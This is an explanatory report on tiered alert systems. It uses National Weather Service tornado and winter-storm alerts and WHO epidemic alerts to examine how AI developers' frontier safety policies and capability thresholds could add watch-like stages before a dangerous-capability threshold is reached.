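# Watch and Warning Tiers for Emerging AI Capabilities

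## What alert tiers and AI capability thresholds are

A tiered alert system informs people about a danger in steps, with a stated trigger and a recommended action at each step. Weather services and epidemic surveillance programs use such systems to distinguish routine monitoring from watches and warnings. A watch means a danger has become likely enough to prepare for, but it is still uncertain whether, when or where it will arrive. A warning means the danger is present or very likely, and people should protect themselves now.

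Since 2023, AI developers have published rules that look a little like these alerts. The rules describe levels of AI ability, known as capability thresholds, at which the developer should add stronger safeguards. How closely they resemble the alerts matters in practice, because some safeguards take a long time to build, and a developer that starts work only after a dangerous ability appears will finish them late.

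### One storm, from outlook to warning

On Friday, April 17, 2026, thunderstorms produced 28 tornadoes in the part of central Illinois covered by the Lincoln weather office, the most it has recorded in a day. According to the National Weather Service (2026), nobody died or suffered a major injury. The largest population center in the storms' path was Bloomington-Normal, two adjoining cities in McLean County.

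The Storm Prediction Center in Norman, Oklahoma, is the national office that forecasts severe thunderstorms. A week before that Friday, its *Day 4-8 Convective Outlook* (2026) of April 10 marked the day "predictability too low". Two days later, the center's map showed a 15% severe-weather area for the same date. By the Friday itself, the center had raised the forecast to an "Enhanced Risk", level 3 of 5, along a corridor that The Watchers (2026), a hazard news site, described as running from northern Oklahoma through Illinois and into Wisconsin.

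These were all outlooks, the lowest tier, and households need to do little in response to one. The National Weather Service advises people to begin preparing before the day of the storm. In an outlook for another storm ten days later, it asked people to review their safety procedures and keep following the radio or other media for watches and warnings.

Storms had formed over eastern Missouri and were heading north into Illinois. At 3:32 that afternoon, after a conference call between the Storm Prediction Center and the local offices, forecasters issued a tornado watch with McLean County on its eastern edge. Nobody knew whether a tornado would hit any towns, or which ones. During a watch, the National Weather Service tells households to discuss their emergency plans, check their supplies and safe rooms, and be ready to move quickly, but they can otherwise carry on with their evening.

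At 8:43 pm the Lincoln office issued the National Weather Service's *Tornado Warning* (2026) for parts of three counties, including the cities of Bloomington and Normal. Forecasters had seen rotation on the radar in storms moving east at 60 mph, and they expected those storms near the two cities at about 8:50. The office told people to take cover now, which for most people means going to a basement or an interior room on the lowest floor, away from windows, and for anyone in a mobile home means going to the nearest solid building. The National Weather Service's *Damage Survey* (2026) reports that tornadoes touched down on the edges of both cities at 8:57 and lists no injuries from them. The lead time, the gap between an alert and the arrival of the danger, was 14 minutes for the warning and nearly five and a half hours for the watch.

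### The five parts of a tiered system

Take the weather out of this story and five parts remain. Any tiered alert system needs all of them.

Each tier depends on a measurement, and the watch and the warning used different measurements rather than a low and a high threshold on the same one. For the watch, forecasters looked at unstable air, winds that changed with height, and storms already growing upstream to judge whether tornadoes could form. Half an hour later, the Lincoln office sent up an extra weather balloon to get a better reading. For the warning, forecasters looked for rotation in a particular storm to judge whether a tornado was forming.

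An alert system needs a trigger, the stated observation or probability that moves an alert from one tier to the next. For a tornado warning, rotation on radar or a sighting by a trained spotter is enough. The Weather Service had settled this in advance, so the forecaster on shift at 8:43 mostly had to judge what the radar showed, rather than whether rotation was worth alarming two cities about.

Different organizations can issue different tiers of alert. For example, the Storm Prediction Center issues tornado watches, which often cover many counties or even several states. Local forecast offices issue tornado warnings, which cover areas about the size of a city or a small county.

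Each alert tier needs its own action, because otherwise it gives people information but nothing to do. The action becomes more disruptive as the danger becomes more certain. During a tornado watch, checking the safe room takes a few minutes, so it makes sense even if most watches bring no tornado to most of the households they cover. Sheltering stops everything else a family is doing, and people will not do it all afternoon when a tornado is only possible.

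The rule for ending an alert is the easiest part to forget. The 8:43 warning was set to expire at 9:30 pm. At 6 pm that evening, the National Weather Service (2026) had cancelled a severe thunderstorm warning for northern Fulton County because the storm had moved out of the area, but the tornado watch for that part of the state stayed in force until 11 pm. An alert can therefore come down one tier at a time, so people who leave the basement still know that dangerous weather is possible. According to IPM Newsroom's *Tornado reported in Champaign County* (2026), forecasters let the tornado watch lapse in the eastern counties at about 11 pm too.

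### Likelihood and severity

The National Weather Service's *Watch, Warning, and Advisory Definitions* distinguishes a watch from a warning by how sure forecasters are, not by how severe the weather will be. Forecasters issue a watch when the risk has gone up significantly but it is still uncertain whether, where or when the event will happen. They issue a warning when the event is under way or very probable.

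The Weather Service grades severity separately from certainty. An advisory requires the same certainty as a warning, but it covers events that cause significant inconvenience, while a warning covers threats to life or property. One local office, for example, lists sustained winds of 30 mph for an advisory and 40 mph for a warning.

| How sure forecasters are | Significant inconvenience | Threat to life or property |
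|---|---|---|
| Possible, details uncertain | No separate tier | Watch |
| Happening or very probable | Advisory | Warning |

The Weather Service does not entirely separate likelihood from severity in its tornado alerts. A tornado warning indicates a higher likelihood than a watch. The next tier, the tornado emergency, is for a violent tornado that has already touched down, and it differs from a warning mostly in severity.

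Alert tiers help people prepare only when they represent steps in likelihood. Learning that a danger has gone from "possible" to "very probable" helps people judge how soon to act. A severity ranking, such as second out of three, doesn't show how near the next level is, no matter how many levels the scale has.

### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest of Anthropic's Claude models. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves. When Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in September 2023, large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) were essentially chatbots. By February 2026, when Anthropic revised that policy, they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out multi-step tasks on their own (Anthropic, 2026).

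AI models can develop dangerous abilities along with useful ones, and developers find it hard to predict when. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has such an ability. The standard example is testing whether a model could take the place of an expert adviser and guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind today's safety policies, described an experiment that would settle whether a model helps novices build a weapon. Determined people without relevant expertise would get the model and some basic equipment, try to produce and release a weapon, and be compared with a group that has no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless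 organism, which is slow and expensive. They can have a human expert pose as a future AI in a chat to find out where novices most need help, then build quick automated tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual approach when Karnofsky wrote.

The cheap tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on textbook questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, so a poor score is reassuring. A good score is much harder to interpret, because the model may have memorized similar questions, or it may know the textbook and still be unable to help a beginner at a laboratory bench. A poor score can also mislead if the testers prompted the model badly or did not give it the right tools.

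### The if-then commitment

Most developers that test for such abilities have committed to act on the results. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays releasing or developing the model until they are ready. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of such commitments, together with its plans for testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which used capability thresholds.

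In Karnofsky's biology example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store the model's weights (its learned numbers) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. The weights need this protection because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it.

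Anthropic's original policy, for example, matched levels of capability to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic activated the safeguards for chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. Its February 2026 rewrite of the policy separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. A model crosses the biology threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The safeguards include automatic filters on what users ask and what the model answers.

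*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares the kinds of threshold companies could use. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold would combine the probability of harm with its size, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. This is the closest option to what a forecaster works with, but AI lacks aviation's long record of failures to calculate from. Most companies chose capability thresholds as a compromise. These describe what a model could help someone do, but don't estimate how likely anyone is to do it.

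### A single line

According to METR, most companies compare evaluation results with their thresholds to determine whether a model has crossed them. Some policies have more than one level, and the levels usually differ in severity. At OpenAI, a "High" capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one opens an unprecedented new route. Reaching High does not by itself mean that a model is likely to reach Critical soon, although the names suggest rising alarm.

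The if-then form does provide some early notice. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests show the dangerous ability is fairly near. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalled that one purpose of the idea was to make companies hurry to have safeguards ready before they reached the threshold. But a buffer only moves the threshold earlier, and does not add a stage in which a developer knows the danger is possible, takes steps less demanding than the full response, and keeps investigating.

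Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. In those cases it applied the full safeguards anyway, which is like responding to a weather watch as if it were a warning. That was a reasonable choice while the cost was manageable, and Anthropic says the cost has been reasonable so far. But it also says that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards it once outlined for more capable models on its own, and nobody is likely to take a step that large without clearer evidence that a model has passed the threshold.

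Most AI developers wrote their thresholds as a single line, while weather and health agencies act in steps before a threshold is reached. The question is whether developers have, or could build, similar steps, each with an early measurement, a trigger, and an action modest enough to take while the evidence is still uncertain. Next to the threshold for AI that can automate research in its current policy, Anthropic notes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would set off less demanding safeguards.

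## How weather services decide between a watch and a warning

In the United States, forecasters at 122 local offices and at national centers such as the Storm Prediction Center follow written directives when they issue weather alerts. One directive, the National Weather Service's *WFO Non-Precipitation Weather Products Specification* (2025), defines four kinds of alert for wind, heat, cold and other hazards without rain or snow.

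Weather services issue an outlook three to seven days ahead, when a hazardous event may develop, for people who need a lot of time to prepare. They issue a watch if the risk increases, and a warning once the event is happening or very probable. If the event is likely to be more of a nuisance than a threat, they issue an advisory instead of a warning.

"Very probable" could mean many things. For hazards that build over days, the Weather Service puts a number on it.

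### 30, 50 and 80 percent

Forecasters should issue a watch once there is at least a 50% chance that the event will meet the local criteria for a warning, and the warning itself at 80%. They mention winter storms and similar hazards in an outlook at 30%, according to a directive that Jeff Craven, a regional science chief at the Weather Service, cited in a note to colleagues about these steps.

| Alert | Lowest chance of the event | Typical notice |
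|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 30% | Three to seven days |
| Watch | 50% | 36 to 48 hours |
| Warning or advisory | 80% | About a day |

A watch and a warning use the same physical criteria, but a warning requires a higher probability that they will be met. If a local office's threshold for a winter storm warning is 6 inches of snow, its threshold for a watch is also 6 inches.

Craven showed that this rule produces some odd results. Suppose the warning criterion is 6 inches of snow and the best forecast is exactly 6 inches every day for a week. The snowfall is as likely to be below the forecast as above it, so the chance of reaching 6 inches stays at 50%. Forecasters would mention the storm in an outlook until three days before, then issue a watch two days before. On the last day they couldn't issue a warning, because that requires an 80% chance. There is probably an 80% chance of at least 4 inches,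 which is enough for an advisory, so the town would get an advisory even though the best forecast just meets the warning criterion.

In Craven's second example, the forecast starts at 2 inches and grows by an inch a day. The chance of 6 inches reaches 30% when the forecast is 4 inches, with five days to go. It reaches 80% only on the last day, when the forecast is 8 inches. Under a strict reading of the rule, forecasters should expect about 8 inches before they issue a warning for 6 inches.

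Craven was sure that many forecasters issue the warning when they expect 6 inches. If so, they are acting at about 50%, whatever the directive requires. Craven also doubted that the offices' probabilities were calibrated. If they were, events given an 80% chance would happen about eight times in ten. The percentages are still useful because they give every office the same target, but they only roughly describe what forecasters do.

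### How a watch ends

Forecasters should upgrade a watch for one of these slower hazards to a warning or advisory, or cancel it, at least 12 hours before the event is due to start. Until then, they update the watch at least every 12 hours.

Weather Service forecasters can't just let a watch run out. They may use the code for an expired alert only for warnings and advisories, so for a watch, someone has to decide whether the danger is still coming.

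A warning or advisory stays in force until the event ends or forecasters cancel it, and they update it at least every six to eight hours. Forecasters can upgrade a watch or an advisory to a warning, which is the highest tier.

Forecasters also have to decide how early to issue a watch. The Weather Service encourages them to issue one three or four days ahead when they are confident, but cautions that too many false alarms will make watches less effective. It gives no formula for balancing early notice against the risk of false alarms.

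### What counts as hazardous

Some criteria are similar across the country. A high wind warning typically means sustained winds of at least 40 mph for an hour, or gusts of 58 mph. A freeze warning means temperatures of 32°F or lower during the growing season.

Warning thresholds for snow and heat vary by location. The National Weather Service (NWS) office in Detroit issues a winter storm warning for 6 inches of snow within 8 hours, while the Houston office does so for 1 inch in and around the city. *NWS Seattle Warning, Watch, Advisory Criteria* lists a threshold of 12 inches for the mountains near Seattle.

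Houston's forecasters issue an extreme heat warning when they expect the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, to reach 113°F. The National Weather Service's *WFO GYX Warning Criteria* sets a lower threshold for the office in Gray, Maine, of 105°F for two hours. The Weather Service lets heat criteria vary this much because climates and the effects of heat on residents differ from place to place. It encourages offices to set their own criteria with local health and emergency officials.

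Forecasters can depart even from these local numbers, which both the national directive and Seattle's criteria describe as "guidance only, not strict thresholds". They may issue a warning or advisory below the usual criteria if the timing or other circumstances make the event more dangerous. An early-season heat wave, for example, can justify an advisory at a lower temperature because people have not yet adjusted to the heat. If a storm has cut the power, the Weather Service strongly encourages offices to lower their heat criteria, since many people will have no air conditioning. Seattle's criteria include one such exception for wind. An advisory normally requires gusts of 45 mph, but 35 mph is enough while the trees still have most of their leaves.

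All of these examples lower the threshold for issuing an alert. The directive doesn't list reasons to withhold one when the weather meets the criteria. Forecasters are also supposed to agree on outlooks and watches with neighboring offices, so that alerts don't change at the edge of an office's territory without a reason residents can see.

Forecasters' discretion is useful because a fixed threshold for snow or heat only approximates harm, and the forecaster on shift can often tell when the approximation is poor. That discretion would still worry anyone who wants the decision to follow automatically from a trigger set in advance.

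### Thunderstorms and tornadoes

Forecasters have days to move through the tiers for a winter storm but may have an hour for a thunderstorm, so the system for severe storms works differently.

The Storm Prediction Center's tornado and severe thunderstorm watches cover up to the next eight hours. Under Seattle's criteria, a tornado watch is appropriate when forecasters expect several weak tornadoes, or any tornado that could cause damage rated EF2 or worse on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes from 0 to 5 by the damage they leave. The threat should normally last at least two hours and cover at least 8,000 square miles, roughly the size of New Jersey, but the center can issue a smaller or shorter watch if conditions warrant.

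Local offices then issue warnings for particular storms. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), they should issue a severe thunderstorm warning when radar, satellite images or reliable reports point to wind gusts of at least 58 mph or hail at least 1 inch across. The warning lasts 30 to 60 minutes. The forecaster draws its boundary as a polygon, so it can follow the storm's likely path rather than county lines.

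A tornado warning has no minimum wind speed or size. Forecasters can issue one based on radar evidence or a reliable report, even if the tornado is still forming. The warning expires after 15 to 45 minutes, and forecasters issue a new one if the tornado is likely to continue past that time.

The Gray office's list shows 50% for a winter storm watch and 80% for a winter storm warning, but it shows only the word "High", with no percentage, for tornado, severe thunderstorm and flash flood warnings.

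A forecaster sometimes suspects that a thunderstorm could produce a tornado but is not confident enough to issue a tornado warning. If the storm meets the wind or hail criteria for a severe thunderstorm warning, the forecaster can issue that warning and add the line "tornado possible." People in the storm's path then learn that the risk is higher than the watch suggested, and the office reserves the tornado warning for stronger evidence.

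Watches cover larger areas than warnings, so the Weather Service issues fewer of them, about one for every 41 warnings in 2025. Ken Graham (2026), the agency's director, told emergency managers that it issued 643 tornado and severe thunderstorm watches that year, along with 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings and 3,014 tornado warnings.

### Severity within a warning

The Weather Service uses the same name for warnings of 58 mph and 100 mph gusts, although 100 mph gusts can destroy mobile homes. It therefore adds "impact-based" tags to the warnings to grade the expected damage.

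| Tag on a severe thunderstorm warning | Wind gusts of at least | Or hail of at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 mph | 1 inch (quarter) |
| Considerable | 70 mph | 1.75 inches (golf ball) |
| Destructive | 80 mph | 2.75 inches (baseball) |

A warning's tag can determine whether it automatically sets off an alert on mobile phones. In Seattle's system, a severe thunderstorm warning does so only if it is tagged "destructive", and a flash flood warning only if it is tagged "considerable" or "catastrophic". Every tornado warning goes to phones, while a tornado watch goes out through broadcasters and weather radio. People who are asleep can therefore miss a watch or a routine thunderstorm warning.

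Tornado warnings can carry two tags. One records the evidence, as either "radar indicated" or "observed". The other grades the damage as "considerable" or "catastrophic", and forecasters leave it off most warnings. The catastrophic tag turns the warning into a tornado emergency, and the Weather Service deliberately makes it hard to use. It requires a severe threat to human life, catastrophic damage that is imminent or under way, and confirmation of the tornado by reliable witnesses or by radar, such as radar showing debris in the air. The shift leader must agree, and the Weather Service wants the whole team on duty to contribute to the decision.

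An ordinary tornado warning has none of these requirements, and a single forecaster can issue one on radar evidence. It seems right that warnings are easier to issue than emergencies. A late warning may leave people no time to shelter, whereas an emergency tells people who should already be sheltering that the tornado is exceptionally bad. People would also take emergencies less seriously if offices issued them often.

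### The trouble with "advisory"

The National Weather Service's own research found that its alert terms confuse many people, including many emergency managers and other partners. According to the agency's *Hazard Simplification* proposal, "advisory" is the term people understand least, and they often confuse it with "watch".

People can easily confuse a watch with an advisory, since both sound milder than a warning. Someone who does might treat icy roads expected this evening as only a possibility, or dismiss a possible tornado as a nuisance.

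The proposal would leave two tiers, one for a possible significant event that people should prepare for and one for an imminent or ongoing event that they should act on. The Weather Service then planned to keep the words "watch" and "warning" but replace "advisory" and "special weather statement", a label for even more minor hazards, with plain descriptions. The National Weather Service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* includes the sample headline "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM", which readers can understand without knowing any alert terms.

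The National Weather Service has delayed the change. Its *NWS Advances Major Changes to Hazard Messaging Headlines* gave a date of no earlier than 2024, to leave time for new software and public outreach. *Hazard Simplification Project*, the agency's later set of answers to common questions, moved that to no earlier than 2025. The May 2025 directive for wind, heat and cold still listed eleven kinds of advisory, from frost to volcanic ash, and the agency's page on the new headlines gives no starting date.

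The National Weather Service has gone ahead with smaller changes. In October 2024 it renamed its wind chill alerts as extreme cold alerts (WYDaily, *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold*, 2024), and the following March it changed "excessive heat" to "extreme heat". It has also asked for comments on new fire weather headlines.

Meanwhile, the agency keeps adding phrases for severity. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of "Particularly Dangerous Situation" Wording in Blizzard Warnings* (2026) allows forecasters to use that phrase in blizzard and ice storm warnings starting around October 1, 2026. The public therefore has new wording to learn as well as the old terms. The new wording may do less harm than "advisory" because "particularly dangerous situation" means what it sounds like.

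### How often tornado warnings are right

The Weather Service can score its tornado warnings because it usually finds out afterwards whether a tornado came. Staff compare the warnings with spotters' observations and surveys of storm damage, according to *Severe weather warnings tornadoes* from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency.

The Commerce Department's inspector general commissioned an outside evaluation of the results. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, analyzed tornadoes and warnings from fiscal years 2008 to 2022. There were about 1,400 tornadoes a year on average. The agency has a goal for each of three measures:

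| Measure | Goal | Result, fiscal years 2011 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | At least 72% | Consistently below the goal |
| False alarm ratio | At most 71% | Met the goal in 9 of 12 years |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Consistently below the goal |

The false alarm goal is loose. An office could meet it even if a tornado followed only 29 of every 100 warnings. By contrast, forecasters are supposed to see an 80% chance of a winter storm before they warn of one. The tornado goal is also hard to reconcile with the official definition of a warning, which requires an event to be happening or very probable. The word "warning" seems to cover very different odds for different hazards. Accepting worse odds for tornadoes is sensible, since spending half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught without shelter.

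To measure detection, the Weather Service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments and checks whether each segment fell inside a warning in force at the time. A tornado that forecasters warned of for only half its life counts as half detected. The official figure is the average across all the year's tornadoes.

It calculates lead time from the same segments. Each minute of the tornado gets its own lead time, and a minute without a warning counts as zero. But NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* describes lead time to the public as the time between the warning and the tornado. Bewley and colleagues found that the two methods give different results, and gave the example of a tornado near Dallas on December 13, 2022. It was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, so anyone at the spot where it began had no notice. The official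 method gave it a lead time of 2.65 minutes because people farther along the path did have some notice.

The official method added an average of 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the lead time. This implies a lead time of about 7 minutes under the ordinary definition and about 8 under the official one, both far below the 13-minute goal. Bloomington and Normal got 14 minutes of notice in April 2026, about twice the usual amount.

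Detection and lead time both got worse after 2011, while false alarms improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why, but they found a plausible explanation in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018), which tracked warnings from 1986 to 2016. After a series of tornadoes in the spring of 2011, including the one that hit Joplin, Missouri, forecasters seem to have tried to cut false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence. They issued fewer warnings and missed more tornadoes. A trigger as open as "radar indication" lets forecasters change how much evidence they require, and that change would have been hard to notice without the yearly scores.

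Performance also varied widely among local offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and the evaluators could not say whether experience, training, staffing or something else was responsible. The Weather Service did better with the most severe tornadoes, and has met the lead-time goal for those rated EF3 or higher since 2008. Only about 44 of these occur each year, so they barely affect the overall average.

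A newer method, the Warn-on-Forecast System, could give people considerably more notice. It uses a computer model to predict what a storm will do, so forecasters don't have to wait for signs of a tornado on radar. According to *2025 In a Flash*, an annual report by the National Severe Storms Laboratory, forecasters used it in March 2025 to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado. The Weather Service began using the system as a demonstration that year. If it becomes routine, the difference between a watch and a warning may become less clear, because forecasters would be telling particular towns to get ready based on a prediction.

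The Weather Service can't yet measure whether its warnings save lives. Bewley and colleagues found that it had no data on how the public responds to them, and recommended that it develop a measure based on deaths. NOAA agreed only in part, pointing out that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes, or around 20 a year, kill anyone, and half of those kill one person. The number of deaths also depends on where the tornado goes and what kind of homes are in its way. Even with 1,400 tornadoes a year to learn from, the agency can score its forecasts far more easily than it can measure their effects.

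## How epidemic surveillance raises an alert

Health agencies mostly learn about an epidemic by counting people who are already ill, so they can rarely issue an alert before it begins, as forecasters can with a tornado. Clinics and laboratories report cases each week, and epidemiologists look for unusually high counts. An alert is still valuable at that stage because infections multiply, so responding to the first hundred cases can prevent the next ten thousand.

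### A line above the average

Suppose a district usually records 40 cases of a diarrheal disease a week at this time of year, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation measures how far the weekly counts tend to stray from their average. A common rule puts the alert line two standard deviations above the average, which in this district is 40 + 2 × 10 = 60 cases. Someone would investigate a week with 63 cases, but a week with 58 would need no special response.

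A surveillance system might raise an alert when a district that averages 40 cases a week, with a standard deviation of 10, reports more than 60. If the counts follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary weeks will cross that threshold by chance, or slightly more than one false alarm a year. A national agency that monitors 100 such districts should expect two or three false alarms every week. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations above the average, or 70 cases, cuts that to about one every seven weeks, but the agency then misses more outbreaks. If an outbreak adds 20 cases a week, the expected count rises to 60, so about half of the outbreak weeks would cross the lower threshold and only about one in six would cross the higher one.

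Epidemiologists also have to choose the baseline carefully. Many diseases are seasonal, so they compare this week with the same weeks in earlier years. Past outbreaks in the records can distort the baseline. If nine ordinary weeks average 40 cases with a standard deviation of 10, adding one outbreak week with 140 cases raises the average to 50, the standard deviation to about 33 and the alert line to about 116. The district could then have nearly three times its usual number of cases without setting off an alert. Surveillance programs therefore leave past outbreaks out of the baseline or give them less weight.

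For some diseases, agencies use a fixed number of cases instead of the average. A single confirmed case of Ebola counts as an outbreak in a country that had none.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses two fixed thresholds for meningitis in the belt of African countries where epidemics are common, and they work much like a watch and a warning. In a district of 100,000 people, three suspected cases in a week cross the "alert" threshold, and health workers investigate, send samples to a laboratory and prepare for a vaccination campaign. Ten cases in a week cross the "epidemic" threshold, and the campaign can begin.

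Both meningitis thresholds use the weekly number of cases, whereas a tornado watch and warning use different measures. One measure is enough for meningitis because weekly cases in an epidemic have to reach three before they reach ten.

### When flu season starts, and how bad it is

Influenza comes back every winter, so health agencies set separate thresholds for judging when the season has started and how it compares with earlier ones.

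The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks the share of medical visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. It averages that share over weeks when little flu is circulating and adds two standard deviations, which gives a national baseline of about 3%. A share above the baseline suggests that flu season is under way.

Many European countries use the moving epidemic method, which splits each past season into the weeks before, during and after the epidemic. Epidemiologists average the highest weekly rates from the weeks before past epidemics and set the epidemic threshold at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for that average. To grade intensity, they do a similar calculation with the highest weekly rates during past epidemics, setting three more thresholds that separate low, medium, high and very high.

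The CDC also uses three intensity thresholds, set so that a season has about a 50% chance of reaching the lowest, 10% the middle and 2% the highest. It tracks medical visits, hospital admissions and deaths, and at least two of the three must reach a threshold before the agency gives the season that rating. This prevents a distortion in one measure from deciding the rating, for example when worried people with mild colds drive up medical visits.

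All of these thresholds depend on years of records. A new disease has no such records, so governments have agreed to answer a set of questions instead.

### Four questions and a 24-hour deadline

The International Health Regulations are a legally binding agreement on how countries detect, report and respond to diseases that could cross borders. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and nearly every country is a party to them.

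Annex 2 of the Regulations, which some proposals for reporting AI incidents imitate, is a flowchart for deciding what to report. A few diseases skip the questions, including smallpox and any new subtype of human influenza, because even one case must go to WHO. For other events, officials ask:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
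4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if any two answers are "yes". Officials can often answer "yes" twice before they know what the disease is. A cluster of unexplained deaths among nurses, for example, is serious and unusual whatever caused it. The fourth question is odd because it depends on how other governments might react, sensibly or not.

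National authorities should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and they must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If they know too little to complete the assessment, they should consult WHO. WHO can also pick up reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. WHO still depends heavily on governments that may lose trade and tourism when they report an outbreak.

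The test for notification is deliberately easy to meet, since it covers any event that "may" be an international emergency. *A Call for Action*, an article on applying the Regulations to drug-resistant infections, points out that the head of WHO decides separately whether the event is one. WHO generally doesn't share the information more widely until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or meets one of a few other conditions. A notification therefore works like a watch issued mainly to WHO.

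### Declaring an international emergency

The formal public alert is a "public health emergency of international concern", or PHEIC. It requires an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Regulations don't set a minimum number of cases or a minimum probability for declaring one.

WHO's Director-General makes the decision after consulting the affected country, weighing the scientific evidence and the Annex 2 criteria, and seeking advice from an emergency committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the country cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to the committee, but the Director-General still makes the final decision.

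The Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how much judgment it takes to raise an alert. By May 16, laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri province, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). But eight of the first 13 samples were positive, and there were also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two travelers from the Congo, with no apparent link to each other, had also tested positive in Kampala, Uganda. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took these findings as a sign that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had detected, and declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) on May 17.

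Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before the emergency committee had met, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*. The committee met two days later and agreed. If the trigger had been a set number of confirmed cases, WHO would have had to wait for laboratory results, and the shortage of testing was one reason to suspect that the outbreak was large.

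A PHEIC comes with "temporary recommendations", which are advice and not orders. For Ebola, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) graded them by each country's risk:

| Countries | Risk, as WHO rated it on May 22 | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The Congo and Uganda | Very high (the Congo), high (Uganda) | Isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days, screen departing travelers |
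| Countries that share a land border with them | High | Arrange laboratory testing, form rapid response teams, stock protective equipment near the border |
| All others | Low | Inform travelers, and prepare to recognize and care for an arriving patient |

The PHEIC is a single alert for the whole world, but the advice to neighboring countries resembled a watch, because they were to prepare for a disease that might not reach them. The trigger for moving up was clear, since any country that found a case was to switch to the full recommendations for affected countries. WHO advised every country against suspending flights or refusing entry to travelers from the Congo and Uganda.

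Temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, so WHO has to review the evidence again and decide whether to extend them. The Ebola committee met for a second time in August and a third time in November. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and ends when the Director-General decides that the event no longer fits the definition. The COVID-19 PHEIC ended this way in May 2023, more than three years after it was declared, according to WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026).

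### 2009: a scale that measured spread

WHO once had a more detailed scale for influenza. Under the version in force in 2009, phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that mostly infected animals or caused only small clusters of human cases. Phase 4 meant a virus was spreading steadily between people in at least one community. Phase 5 required such spread in two countries in the same WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, required it in a second region too.

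WHO's triggers for its pandemic phases were good in one sense, because anyone with the case reports could check whether they had been met. When a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later. It declared phase 6 on June 11, when there were nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries.

The phases did not measure how ill people became. On the day of the declaration, Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, described the pandemic as moderate in severity, and most patients recovered without treatment. Phase 6 would also have applied to a virus as deadly as the one that killed tens of millions of people from 1918.

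This mattered because governments had tied their plans to the phases. Many had prepared for a far deadlier virus, such as bird flu, and some had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6. They ended up with more vaccine than people wanted. Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the threat, and some alleged that drug companies had influenced the agency. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, which is comparable to seasonal flu, although more of the victims were young.

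An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, a former dean of Harvard's school of public health, reviewed the episode in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the phases as needlessly complex and said WHO lacked a consistent way to describe severity.

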